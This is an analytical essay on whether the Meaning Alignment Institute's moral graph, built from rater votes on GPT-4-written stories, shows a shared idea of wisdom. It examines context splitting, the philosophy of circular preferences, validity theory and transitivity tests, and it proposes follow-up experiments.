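Suppose that a graph has K equally common contexts and that each link falls into one of them at random. Take a cycle of k links. The first link can be in any context, and each of the other k − 1 links has a 1 in K chance of being in the same one. The chance that the whole cycle lies within one context is therefore

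(1/K)ᵏ⁻¹ = K⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

With ten contexts, one cycle of three links in a hundred survives, and one cycle of four in a thousand. Applying these chances to the coin-flip baseline gives the expected number of cycles of three or four values within a single context:

| Contexts | Three-link cycles that survive | Four-link cycles that survive | Expected short cycles, random graph | Expected short cycles, 17 groups of five |
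|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled) | 100% | 100% | 0.97 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 11% | 3.7% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The last column matters most because it covers the grouped arrangement, where finding only one cycle looked like strong evidence. Assigning the links to six contexts at random would remove nearly all of the 12 short cycles expected there, even if the raters did not agree. If each of the 100 links had its own context, no cycle could lie within one context, whatever the raters thought.

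Real contexts are not random, though, and some of the differences would let more cycles survive. GPT-4 compared similar cards, which tend to suit similar situations, so neighbouring links probably share a context more often than they would by chance. If each of the other two links in a triangle had an 80% chance of sharing the first link's context, 64% of three-link cycles would survive. Some contexts are also likely to be much more common than others. If one of ten contexts covered half the links and the other nine split the rest equally, about 13% of three-link cycles would survive, compared with 1% if all ten were equally common. The Meaning Alignment Institute also describes a link as holding "within a set of contexts", and any links with several contexts would have more chances to share one.

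Splitting comparisons by context would also reduce the number of cycles. In Klingefjord and colleagues' example, the process starts from a context about motivation, and a prompt then picks two relevant values. A model prompted to find progress "when motivation is an issue" might well propose the move from discipline to curiosity. If the context were "when the novelty of a hobby has worn off", the same model might propose the reverse. Raters could reasonably approve both, and the two links would not count as a conflict because their contexts differ. The choice of context would then have separated the judgments most likely to clash.

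### How many contexts the trial had

Klingefjord and colleagues don't say how many contexts there were, but they show winning values for two contexts in each of the three scenarios, so there were at least six if no phrase was used in two scenarios. If the links were split equally among six contexts, each would have about 17. If those 17 links connected 18 values in one piece, the context would contain no loops, so it couldn't contain any cycles.

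Elsewhere, however, the paper says that "the context is simply the prompt" in the experiments, which would mean only three contexts, one for each scenario. The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design tied each link to a prompt, so the remark may describe an earlier version. If the remark is correct, splitting by context would have made little difference, because most links probably joined values from the same scenario. The earlier estimate for three separate scenarios, 2.6 short cycles, would then be the better baseline.

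The paper also leaves open whether the one cycle lay within a single context or ran across several. Two clues point to a single context. First, the researchers ignored the cycle's links when they ranked the values in each context separately. A cycle spread over several contexts would not have disturbed these rankings, so they would have had no need to ignore it. Second, they say that a cycle may call for a vote or for separate personalised models, which makes sense only if its links really conflict. Still, they may have noticed the cycle in a drawing of the whole graph.

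If the researchers counted cycles within each of six or more contexts, and links fell into these contexts more or less at random, raters who flipped coins would have produced at most one short cycle about 97% of the time, even in the grouped arrangement. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the count would provide almost no evidence about whether raters share an idea of wisdom.

If the cycle count pooled all contexts, the context labels removed no cycles and cannot explain the low count. The result would even be somewhat more impressive than the coin-flip baseline suggests, because raters who adjusted their judgments to each context would tend to create extra cycles in a pooled graph. Every link has a context by definition, so anyone with the exported graph could count cycles both within each context and across all of them.

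### Why pooling can create false conflicts

There are good reasons to attach contexts to links. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that much disagreement about values arises because people live in different circumstances. One person lives in a city and another in a small town, or one is single and another has a family of 12. Averaging their values would lose information about which value is useful where. The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that doctors and military leaders learn special values from experience in their roles, which a short list of general principles can't capture. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that developers need to specify where people will use a model before they decide how to align it.

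The institute's example of a false conflict is a World Values Survey question about whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. Some people agree and some disagree, but respondents aren't asked when they find each one valuable. A person who trusts science when choosing a cancer treatment and faith when a parent is dying could answer either way, so two people with this same outlook could give opposite answers.

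Context can also change within one conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a user who asks for advice on a hard question and then begins to panic. The value that was wisest at the start may no longer be the wisest, and a graph that pooled the two moments would record the change in situation as a disagreement.

Contexts can also be too narrow. *[Rough notes, BAIS] Human values and cyclical preferences*, a set of informal working notes, considers how finely an observer should describe people's choices when inferring their values. A description that leaves out the time or place may make someone look inconsistent for hugging a friend on one occasion but not on another. But if the description is too detailed, everyone looks more rational than they are, and even well-known biases disappear from the data.

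As a check, the notes suggest choosing a description coarse enough that those biases stay visible. A similar check would suit the moral graph. If raters are known to disagree about a pair of values, but the disagreement disappears once their judgments are sorted by context, the contexts may be too narrow.

### When redescription empties the rule

Philosophers of rational choice have encountered a more general version of this problem. Most theories of rational preference require transitivity, which circular preferences violate. But someone defending those preferences can always claim that one of the options was really two different options.

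*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells the standard example, which comes from John Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, though he has an understandable reason for each.

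We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two options. Maurice then prefers, in order, staying at home without being a coward, visiting Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward. His choices are the same, but his preferences are now transitive.

The same trick works for anyone. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", the cycle becomes a line:

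A (against B) > B > C > A (against C)

Filipović imagines an investor named Herb who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb has no good reason for this pattern, yet redescribing the options by context makes his preferences transitive just as easily as Maurice's. If nothing limits how we may describe the options, requiring transitivity rules out no set of preferences.

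Forbidding all redescription would go too far in the other direction. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) summarises an example from the economist Amartya Sen that shows why. A friend offers you one of two pieces of fruit and will eat the other herself. You take a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. Your choices form a cycle only if we leave out the politeness. Sen used cases like this in a 1993 article on the internal consistency of choice to argue that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person was trying to do.

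Broome answered by allowing only some redescriptions. He argued that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and he called such a difference a justifier. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, that makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may count it as a separate option. Herb may not do the same, because a Fiat share earns the same return whichever share he turned down to buy it.

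### A rule for keeping contexts apart

Broome's answer suggests that the moral graph should keep two contexts separate, for a given pair of values, only if the difference between them is a reason to judge that pair differently. In the parenting example, a child who never sleeps may need firm rules more than a bored child does, so the difference is relevant to whether discipline is the wiser value.

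Other contexts would fail the test. The 2023 report gives "when the user is in distress" as an example of a context, and the 2024 paper gives "When advising someone in distress". No pair of values could plausibly need a different order in these two situations. If the graph contained both phrases, counting cycles separately for each could miss a real cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues describe in detail how they merged duplicate cards but mention no such step for duplicate contexts.

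The researchers' use of contexts is less open to abuse than Herb's excuse, because raters saw the context before they voted, and nobody invented one afterwards to break a cycle. Two judgments could still contradict each other within the same context, so the graph could in principle fail the test. The worry is how often it could fail, which depends on how many contexts there were and how GPT-4 chose them.

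Filipović shows another difficulty with Broome's rule by changing Maurice's story. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this feeling is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But to know that, we first have to decide whether it is reasonable for Maurice to let such a feeling count. The rule is circular here because it gives no independent way to settle either question.

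The moral graph would face the same difficulty. Someone has to judge which differences between contexts are relevant, and that is itself a judgment about wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a method that needs no final standard of what is good, so they could not easily appeal to one here. GPT-4 currently makes this judgment whenever it writes a context.

In 1996, James Dreier proposed letting the person who holds the preferences settle the matter. As Mamou reports, Dreier would ask whether Maurice cares how the option he chooses relates to the one he turns down. Maurice shows that he does if he would prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, or had noticed but didn't care, they are irrational.

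Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails the test because her special reason concerns a different pair. Dreier could extend the test to every pair, but Mamou thinks it unreasonable to expect people to examine so many imaginary choices before anyone accepts how they see their options.

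Dreier's approach would be more practical for the moral graph than for Maurice. Maurice can only imagine his answer, because he can never face a choice between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", but raters can compare any two values in any context. If someone claims that discipline beats a healthy family environment only when a child stays up all night, we can ask raters about the same two values when motivation is an issue. If they give the same answer in both contexts, we have a reason to pool the contexts for this pair.

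Filipović doubts that any rule for redescribing options will work and proposes to stop splitting them. On this view, transitivity is required in only some areas of choice. For the moral graph, this would mean pooling the contexts and accepting that judgments of wisdom sometimes form cycles without anyone having made a mistake. The number of cycles would then help show where values can be ranked, but a low number would no longer be a simple sign of good judgment.

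### Whether context affected people's choices

All of this assumes that raters paid attention to context. In one step of the trial, participants picked wise cards for their scenario, and they chose cards written for it no more often than the others (38.2% against 38.3%). Either the values apply widely, as Klingefjord and colleagues conclude, or people chose whatever sounded good and hardly considered the scenario.

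The way the software selected cards weakens both readings. It took the 12 cards that people had picked most often when shown them and the 12 newest, ranked these by similarity to the participant's own value, and showed the top six. Participants therefore saw a card from another scenario only if it resembled what they had just said about the current one. The equal rates show that people like cards close to their own value wherever those cards come from, but not how people would have responded to a typical card from another scenario.

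The sample was probably big enough to show a large difference. The 500 participants, with six cards each, had up to 3,000 opportunities to pick a card. If about half of these involved cards from the participant's own scenario, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 3.5 percentage points.

But equal averages can conceal strong effects of context. Suppose that two cards come from the abortion scenario, and that people pick them at these rates:

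| Card | Picked in the abortion scenario | Picked in the parenting scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Offering comfort | 60% | 20% |
| Setting limits | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

These people pay close attention to the situation, yet on average they pick cards from their own scenario no more often than people in the other scenario do. Comparing how often people picked the same card in different scenarios would show this, but the paper reports only overall rates.

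The result is also about a different task than the one that produced the links. People can think two values are wise in both scenarios but rank them differently in each. The same context, such as a user in distress, can arise in more than one scenario, so a value may apply to both abortion and parenting and still depend on context.

Even so, the figures cast some doubt on the case for fine distinctions. Even a change as large as switching the subject from an unwanted pregnancy to unfinished homework made no measurable difference to how often people found a card wise. Anyone who wants to keep two contradictory links separate because one applies "when the user is in distress" and the other "when the user has a decision to make" should therefore have to show that raters would judge the pair differently in those two contexts.

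## Shared orderings that are not orderings by wisdom

If every rater in the 2023 trial had ignored wisdom and approved a move only when the second card's title came earlier in the alphabet, the graph would have no cycles. A path that moves earlier in the alphabet at every step cannot return to its starting title. This rule also fits two results from the trial, in which "Igniting Curiosity" beat "Inspiring Discipline" and "Faith-anchored personal growth" came out above "Religious Adherence".

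The same is true of any quality, or fixed combination of qualities, that gives each card one score. A lack of cycles may therefore be evidence that raters share an ordering, but it doesn't show what quality they are ordering the cards by. Wasson and colleagues similarly argue that a language model that weighs moral values must make transitive choices, but that a process with no moral content could produce them too. They also cite studies that found transitive choices in animals.

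### Rival standards and what they predict

Nobody thinks that raters used the alphabet, but other standards are more plausible:

| Standard | Which card wins | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Social desirability | The one that sounds more admirable | Ratings of how admirable each card sounds on its own predict the links |
| Popularity | The one that more people already favour | Ranks by PageRank follow simple vote counts |
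| Generality | The one that covers more concerns | Links run from narrow cards to broad ones |
| Length | The one with more detail | Word counts predict the links |
| Gentle tone | The one that listens or guides instead of instructing | Links rarely run from a permissive card to a firm one |
| Fit with a chatbot | The one that suits an AI adviser | The order changes if the same cards describe a priest or a parent |

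"Informed Autonomy" rose by PageRank while slipping in the vote count, which should not have happened if raters had simply favoured popular values. This is slight evidence against popularity as the explanation for the shared ordering, but it comes from only one value out of 85.

The evidence on tone is ambiguous. Klingefjord and colleagues report signs that winning values are less ideological than the cards they beat. In their example, "Faith-anchored personal growth" beat "Religious Adherence", a card that mentions loyalty and the consequences of not adhering. They count this as a strength of the method because it makes the graph harder for political or religious campaigns to capture. But raters who merely disliked firm or partisan language would have produced the same result.

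Raters may have ordered values by how well they suit a chatbot rather than by wisdom. This is hard to rule out because raters had several advisers in mind at once. The two parenting cards describe what ChatGPT should do for a user, the scenario is about what a parent should do for a child, and the astronomy story is about neither. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a person, such as a human therapist. A rater could think that a priest should put religious adherence first and that ChatGPT should not.

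### Generality and the published links

Ordering by generality is the alternative closest to the researchers' definition, under which a value is wiser if someone who has learned it no longer needs the old one. A card called "Giving good advice" is so general that it would meet that condition when compared with nearly every other card, without containing any insight.

The Meaning Alignment Institute answered this objection in a footnote to its 2023 report. All the cards come from the same interview process, so the two cards in a story should have roughly the same level of detail. The researchers say they want links to run towards more "comprehensive" values, in Ruth Chang's sense, not more "general" ones.

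A shared process makes large differences in detail less likely but doesn't exclude them. The rules for merging duplicate cards require both to have roughly the same level of detail, which suggests that the researchers expected some variation. Even a small difference could decide a close comparison.

The discipline and curiosity cards support the researchers' reply. The discipline card lists four items in 25 words, and the curiosity card lists three in 24. Neither list contains the other. The curiosity card is longer overall, at 42 words to 31, because its summary is longer, but it is no more general.

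The other published examples are less detailed, so judging them involves some interpretation:

| Less wise value | Wiser value | Is the winner more general? | Is it gentler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspiring discipline | Igniting curiosity | No | Yes |
| Religious adherence | Faith-anchored personal growth | Perhaps | Yes |
| Helping a confused person follow their intuition | Helping them engage with their confusion | No | No clear difference |
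| Listing diverse viewpoints | Helping the user think critically about them | No | No clear difference |

Generality explains at most one of these results. A gentle tone would explain the first two but not the last two, where both cards leave the decision to the user. The last row also counts against the version of the chatbot explanation in which raters just rewarded familiar behaviour, because the institute says ChatGPT often listed viewpoints at the time. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate their method, and four results can't represent 100 links.

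### What psychologists ask of a measure

Psychologists have long had to decide what a consistent set of answers measures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and with the students' reactions to painful electric shocks. If the scores are unrelated to social class and career aims, ambition becomes less likely.

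Cronbach and Meehl validate a construct by placing it in a network of predictions and checking whether the predictions hold. Consistency within the test is only one part of this, and it supports the construct only if the theory calls for it. They warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity". A habit of answering in a certain way, whatever the question, makes answers more consistent without making them better. In one test of how well students interpreted data, scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true".

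Having few cycles is a form of internal consistency, so the moral graph needs other successful predictions. The rise of "Informed Autonomy" is one, if we expect people with relevant experience to have wiser values. We should also expect people's own lives to mostly follow the direction of the links. The only detailed life story in the paper, from the woman behind "Religious Adherence", goes in nearly the opposite direction.

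Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set two more specific requirements. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, and measures of different traits should not agree too closely. Ratings from a 1934 study of schoolchildren met neither requirement. Children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child, known as a halo effect.

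Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods "reliability" and reserve "validity" for agreement between methods that differ as much as possible. When 15 people read the same story and give the same answer, their agreement is evidence of reliability.

The 2023 trial also asked about wisdom in a second way, by having participants pick wise cards for their scenario. These picks probably make up the vote count in which "Informed Autonomy" fell. If so, the two measures of wisdom moved in opposite directions for this card, and the result that counts against popularity also counts against agreement between the methods. Comparing the two measures across all 85 cards would show whether they usually agree.

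The trial provides no evidence on the second requirement. The researchers didn't ask anyone to rate the cards for kindness, admirability or tone, so we can't tell whether a ranking by wisdom would differ from a ranking by any of these.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler and stricter test, under which a measure is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They think researchers should study how the attribute produces the answers instead of how it relates to other attributes, which is what Cronbach and Meehl recommend studying.

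The distinction matters if wiser cards also tend to be gentler. Raters who cared only about tone would then produce a graph that agreed with independent measures of wisdom, even though wisdom had not caused their votes. Applying the stricter test requires knowing why raters voted as they did. Klingefjord and colleagues publish a full interview and the steps behind one story, but they don't include any rater's reasons for approving or rejecting a move.

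### How people in twelve countries perceive wisdom

Independent research suggests that people have similar ideas of wisdom. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, studied about 2,700 people in 16 samples, including university students in the United States, Slovak adults and members of the Meitei community in India. Participants imagined ten people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The ten included a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and the participant.

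Each participant compared one of these people with the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically and caring for others' feelings. With nine comparisons on each characteristic, this came to as many as 171 answers. Participants then rated how wise each person was. Rudnev and colleagues looked for characteristics that went together and found the same two broad dimensions in all eight of the cultural regions they compared:

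| | Reflective Orientation | Socio-Emotional Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Typical characteristics | Thinking before acting, controlling emotions, using past experience | Caring for others' feelings, considering their perspectives, recognising that one might be wrong |
| Correlation with rated wisdom | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Effect on rated wisdom with the other dimension held constant | 0.51 | −0.15 |
| Average correlation between regions in where they placed the ten people | 0.97 | 0.81 |

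Participants gave the highest wisdom ratings to people they saw as both highly reflective and highly caring. But when two people seemed equally reflective, participants usually rated the more caring one as slightly less wise. This effect was not significant in North America, South America or Morocco.

Even before we look at the graph, these results make it more plausible that 500 Americans share an idea of wisdom. But the samples were not representative, and Rudnev and colleagues note that a standard questionnaire may make cultures look alike. The two dimensions also correlated at 0.69, which could mean that participants partly judged each person by an overall impression. If so, the study has the same halo problem as the moral graph.

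The study measures what people think a wise person is like, whereas the researchers' definition of "wiser" is about whether one value makes another unnecessary in a given context. The two ideas overlap, because someone who considers many perspectives is more likely to find a value that balances them. But a person can replace an old value with a better one without becoming more reflective in general. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the question about becoming wiser as a "proxy" for whether the new value is more comprehensive. If raters used the everyday idea of wisdom that Rudnev and colleagues found, the graph may reflect a real and shared idea of wisdom, but not the one in the definition.

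We can also check the links against the everyday idea of wisdom. For North Americans, caring more did not clearly make a person seem wiser when reflection was held constant. If the links follow this idea, gentler cards should win mainly when they are also more reflective. Engaging with confusion and thinking critically about viewpoints fit this pattern. The move from discipline to curiosity fits less well, because self-control belongs to Reflective Orientation, while noticing when someone's eyes light up is closer to Socio-Emotional Awareness.

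The story may explain why raters approved that move anyway. Its narrator looks back on experience, recognises a change and draws a lesson from it, all of which people associate with wisdom. The narrator of the invented guitar story, which runs from curiosity to discipline, does the same. Raters with a genuine, shared idea of wisdom might approve both stories because each narrator has become more reflective, whichever value the narrator ends up with.

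### Two dimensions and one ordering

Having two dimensions doesn't rule out a single ordering. The results of Rudnev and colleagues can be written as a formula for rated wisdom, leaving out a constant:

W = 0.51R − 0.15S + 0.09RS

where R is a person's score for Reflective Orientation and S is the score for Socio-Emotional Awareness. The last term means that caring lowers rated wisdom when R is below about 1.7 on the model's scale (0.15 ÷ 0.09) and raises it above that point. If raters applied a fixed formula like this to values cards, each card would have one score and the graph would have no cycles.

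Raters might instead differ in which dimension they use. If scores follow a normal distribution, two dimensions with correlation r put a random pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

or about 74% when r is 0.69. Suppose the dimensions were as closely related in values cards as in people, and that half the raters judged only by reflection and half only by care. The two halves would disagree about 26% of pairs, or around 18 of the 71 candidate links. The institute removed only two over direction, which is some evidence that raters combined the dimensions in similar ways, though milder answers than "loss" could have hidden disagreement.

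A shared idea of wisdom with two dimensions can also produce cycles. Suppose all raters agree on these scores:

| Card | Reflection | Care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

They also agree that a card is wiser if it is more reflective by at least two points, and that otherwise the more caring card is wiser. A beats B and B beats C on caring, because the differences in reflection are small, but C beats A on reflection. The raters' judgments therefore form a cycle even though they agree completely about wisdom.

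The 2023 procedure could easily have missed a cycle like this, because GPT-4 grouped similar cards, and A and C are the least alike. Without a comparison between A and C, the finished graph would be C → B → A, with the most caring card at the top.

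## Experiments that could separate the explanations

A researcher who suspected a hidden cycle like this one could ask raters to compare A and C. Filling every such gap in the 2023 graph would take 214,200 votes (60 on each of 3,570 pairs), or 71,400 people judging three stories each. Comparing every pair would be easier with a set of seven values, which has only 21 pairs.

### Comparing every pair among seven values

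Seven values form 35 groups of three. If coin flips decided all 21 directions, we would expect 8.75 circular triads, the groups of three that Kendall counted. There would be none at all with probability

7! ÷ 2²¹ ≈ 0.24%

and three or fewer with probability 3.3%. Now suppose that raters share an order and that the votes reproduce it for 95% of pairs. Three or fewer circular triads would then turn up roughly 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 24. For the 2023 graph, the estimate was between 1.3 and 4.8. A sceptic who gave a common standard a 20% chance would now raise that to about 86%, on the strength of a graph with a fifth as many links.

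The seven cards should be drawn at random from one scenario, because a language model might pick cards that are easy to rank, and they should all share one context. Raters should also be able to answer that two values are parallel concerns. If they often do, the graph will have gaps again and the researchers will need a new baseline, but the gaps will reflect what raters think.

Wasson and colleagues used this design for seven moral principles, but their raters were language models. In the moral graph trial, the closest check on people's judgments was a question about whether a value had a fair place between its neighbours. A repeat could swap the two neighbours for half the participants. If nearly as many of them called the swapped order fair, the original 89% would be weak evidence that people agreed with the graph's order.

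### Telling every story both ways

To find out whether raters would approve the reverse of each move, researchers need two stories for each pair and different people to judge them. With 21 pairs and 30 votes per story, that takes 21 × 2 × 30 = 1,260 votes. If each person judges three stories, 420 people would be enough, fewer than the 500 in the original trial.

If raters share a standard, one story in each pair should win a majority and the other should lose, whereas both should win if raters approve whatever they read. A gap of eight votes between the two stories, such as 20 yes votes against 12, would be statistically significant at the 5% level. A single pair would often miss smaller preferences, but the 1,260 votes together would give the overall rate of yes votes to within about three percentage points.

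To keep the two stories similar in quality, researchers should match them on length, detail and style. They should not keep rewriting until both are equally convincing. If one move really is foolish, even a skilled writer may struggle to make it convincing, and rewriting would erase the difference the researchers want to measure. They should also write several stories for each direction so that one clumsy story does not decide the result.

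In its August 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute worried that the chatbot might "lead the witness" when it helped people put their values into words. Two-way stories would check for a similar problem at the voting stage.

These experiments would also test whether raters endorse a deliberate cycle. Any three of the seven values can form a cycle in two directions, so the 42 stories already contain 70 possible cycles. If each rater has a 70% chance of saying yes to any story, a majority would endorse all three moves in about 95% of these cycles. If the chance is 50%, this would happen in about five of the 70. If raters all follow the same order of values without error, it would never happen.

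This test can also identify cycles that raters could agree on, like the one between reflective and caring cards. Raters judging by such a cycle would approve all three moves in one direction and reject all three in the other, while raters who agree with any story would approve the moves in both directions.

### Changing the stories, contexts and question

The simplest way to remove the influence of stories is to show participants two cards side by side, without a story, and ask which is wiser. If the same order appears, the stories did not create it. A weaker order would be harder to interpret, because the stories may have helped participants understand the question as well as influenced their answers. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the comparison as difficult and found that participants could manage it with the help of a story. Researchers could instead explain "wiser" with an example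 unrelated to the seven cards, then leave the stories out.

Another model could write the stories, but its preferences might resemble GPT-4's. People would be better, especially if the researchers paid them equally to argue for each direction. The paper on the trial suggests using participants' own stories. If many people describe moving from discipline to curiosity and hardly anyone describes the opposite, that also supports the link, even before anyone votes on it.

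Three value cards are enough to test the effect of context. Researchers could take discipline, curiosity and a healthy family environment, and compare all three pairs in each of three contexts, with stories running in both directions for each pair. They should also keep some stories the same and change only the context phrase. If the votes don't change, they should pool those contexts before counting cycles.

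To separate wisdom from other standards, different groups should judge the same pairs of cards by which is kinder, more general or more popular. Two unrelated rankings of seven cards would agree on 17 or more of the 21 pairs only 3.5% of the time. But wisdom and kindness are probably related, so their rankings should agree somewhat. Agreement between a "wiser" group and a "kinder" group should therefore be compared with agreement between two "wiser" groups. If the two "wiser" groups agree on 20 pairs, while each agrees with the "kinder" group on only 14, people are distinguishing wisdom from kindness.

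A new population should also compare the cards without stories at first. Otherwise, Americans and Nigerians might produce similar graphs because they had read the same stories. A disorderly graph could mean either that people had a different idea of wisdom or that they hadn't understood the cards, so researchers would need to check their understanding before drawing a conclusion. The institute's design document warned that the process might work less well for Nigerians than for Europeans and Americans, for example because of differences in English or education.

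With 30 votes for each version of a comparison, the sample sizes are:

| Test | Votes | People, at three judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 pairs, with stories both ways | 1,260 | 420 |
| "Wiser" without stories, two separate groups | 1,260 | 420 |
| "Kinder", "more general" and "more popular", without stories | 1,890 | 630 |
| Three cards in three contexts, with stories both ways | 540 | 180 |
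| "Wiser" without stories, in one new population | 630 | 210 |
| Total | 5,580 | 1,860 |

The total is less than four times the original sample, and none of these people would need the chatbot interview.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Shared idea of wisdom | Another shared standard | No shared standard, hidden by missing comparisons or narrow contexts | Agreement with whatever a story favours |
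|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all 21 pairs in one context | Few circular triads | Few circular triads | About nine | Few if GPT-4 picks consistent directions, about nine if chance picks them |
| Tell stories both ways | One story wins | One story wins | Neither is reliably ahead | Both win |
| Remove or replace the stories | Same order | Same order | Still no order | Order disappears or changes with the writer |
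| Propose deliberate cycles | Raters reject at least one move | Raters reject at least one move | Raters approve a few by chance | Raters approve nearly all |
| Pool contexts or swap labels | Order changes only where the context matters | Order changes only where the context matters | Many cycles after pooling | Votes follow the story, whatever the label |
| Replace "wiser" | Other words give different orders | One other word gives the same order | No stable order for any word | With stories, every word gives the order they favour |
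| Try a new population | Similar order if the idea is common there | Similar order if that standard is common there | No order | Similar order only with the same stories |

The two columns for shared standards differ only in the row for the test that changes the question. Raters could do well on all the other tests and still be judging kindness rather than wisdom.

Real results will be less tidy than the table. Raters may both share a standard and lean towards saying yes. The favoured story would then win easily, but the reverse would sometimes win too. The aim is to measure how much each influence contributes.

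### Measuring disorder when votes are noisy

The number of cycles can exaggerate a small inconsistency. In *Transitivity of preferences*, the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober take a perfect ranking of 102 items and reverse a single comparison. If the two items are two places apart, the reversal creates one cycle of three items. If they are the top and bottom items, the reversal creates 100 such cycles.

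A steadier measure is the smallest number of links whose removal leaves no cycle. It is one in both of these examples, and it was also one in the 2023 graph if that graph had a single cycle. It can never be more than half the links, because reversing an order that conflicts with more than half of them produces one that conflicts with fewer than half. Researchers should judge whether a result is low by comparing it with the same number in simulated coin-flip copies of the graph.

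Researchers should also check the vote margins in each cycle. A cycle that depends on a 16 to 14 vote could easily disappear in a second sample. Regenwetter and his co-authors warn that majority cycles appear by accident most often when opinions are almost evenly split, and that small samples can then mislead statistical tests.

A real majority cycle still doesn't show that anyone's own judgments are inconsistent, as the votes on coal, gas and wind illustrate. Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore test whether a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the data. For raters, let p(A, B) be the share who judge B wiser than A. If each rater has a ranking, then for any three values

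p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1

Suppose that 90% judge B wiser than A and 90% judge C wiser than B. At least 80% must then hold both opinions, and if their rankings are consistent, they must also judge C wiser than A. If only 70% do, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so consistent rankings cannot explain the votes. The votes on coal, gas and wind give exactly 1, so consistent rankings can explain them.

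With five options there are 20 such conditions, and together they are a complete test. With seven there are 70, which are necessary but not sufficient. Small violations may be due to chance, so the researchers use a single statistical test for all the conditions together.

They applied the test to 107 sets of choices pooled across people and found four significant violations, about what chance would produce. They then ran their own experiment on 18 students, who compared each pair of five gambles 20 times in each of three versions. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the conditions significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations with data that broke the rule, the test detected the violation 76.6% of the time on average, so the low number of violations was not simply due to a weak test.

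The experiment also shows that a raw count of circular triads may reveal little. The two data sets with significant violations had 29 and 46 circular triads. Twelve of the data sets without significant violations had more than 29, and six of those twelve fitted the model perfectly.

If the moral graph passed this test, it would mean only that each rater could have a consistent ranking, and those rankings could all be different. A shared standard requires most raters to have roughly the same ranking, apart from mistakes.

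### Following each rater's answers

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that the test can miss inconsistency completely. For example, the preferences in 100 sets of answers about A, B and C could all run in a circle, 66 in one direction and 34 in the other, and the totals would still satisfy the inequality (0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98). A mixture of three consistent rankings gives almost the same totals.

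His remedy is to keep each person's answers together and to ask about each pair twice. If a person's true preference stays the same and each answer is wrong with probability e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). So if 18% of people change their answer, e is 10%.

Birnbaum reanalysed an experiment in which 327 people compared gambles, with every pair shown twice. An earlier analysis, which allowed for errors, had estimated that about 1% were truly inconsistent on one group of three gambles. Among the 183 people who gave the most reliable answers, 77% had the same ranking and 9% had the exact opposite. We need figures like these last two for wisdom, because they show how many people share a ranking as well as how many have a consistent one.

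The two sides disagree about methods, but both think the evidence for circular preferences is weak. *Risky decision making*, an article on the same debate, reports that recent studies failed to replicate the best-known example, from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. But this research concerns gambles, which people can compare by their prizes and odds, and judgments about wisdom may not be as orderly.

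Researchers could fairly easily use Birnbaum's approach in the moral graph trial, because each rater judges three stories and a triangle has three sides. They could give each of the 420 raters the three sides of one triangle, with 12 raters for each of the 35 triangles. Every pair belongs to five triangles, so it would still receive 60 votes.

If raters always picked a direction, but at random, about 105 of the 420 would give circular answers. If each had a consistent ranking and made mistakes on 10% of pairs, about 38 would, even if no two rankings were alike. Comparing answers across raters would then show how far they shared a ranking. To estimate the error rate, the researchers could ask some raters about the same move again with a new story, since people would probably remember the old one.

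This arrangement has a small drawback, because majority cycles are rarer when the same people judge every side of a triangle. If everyone had a random ranking, the expected number of circular triads would fall from 8.75 to about 7.6.

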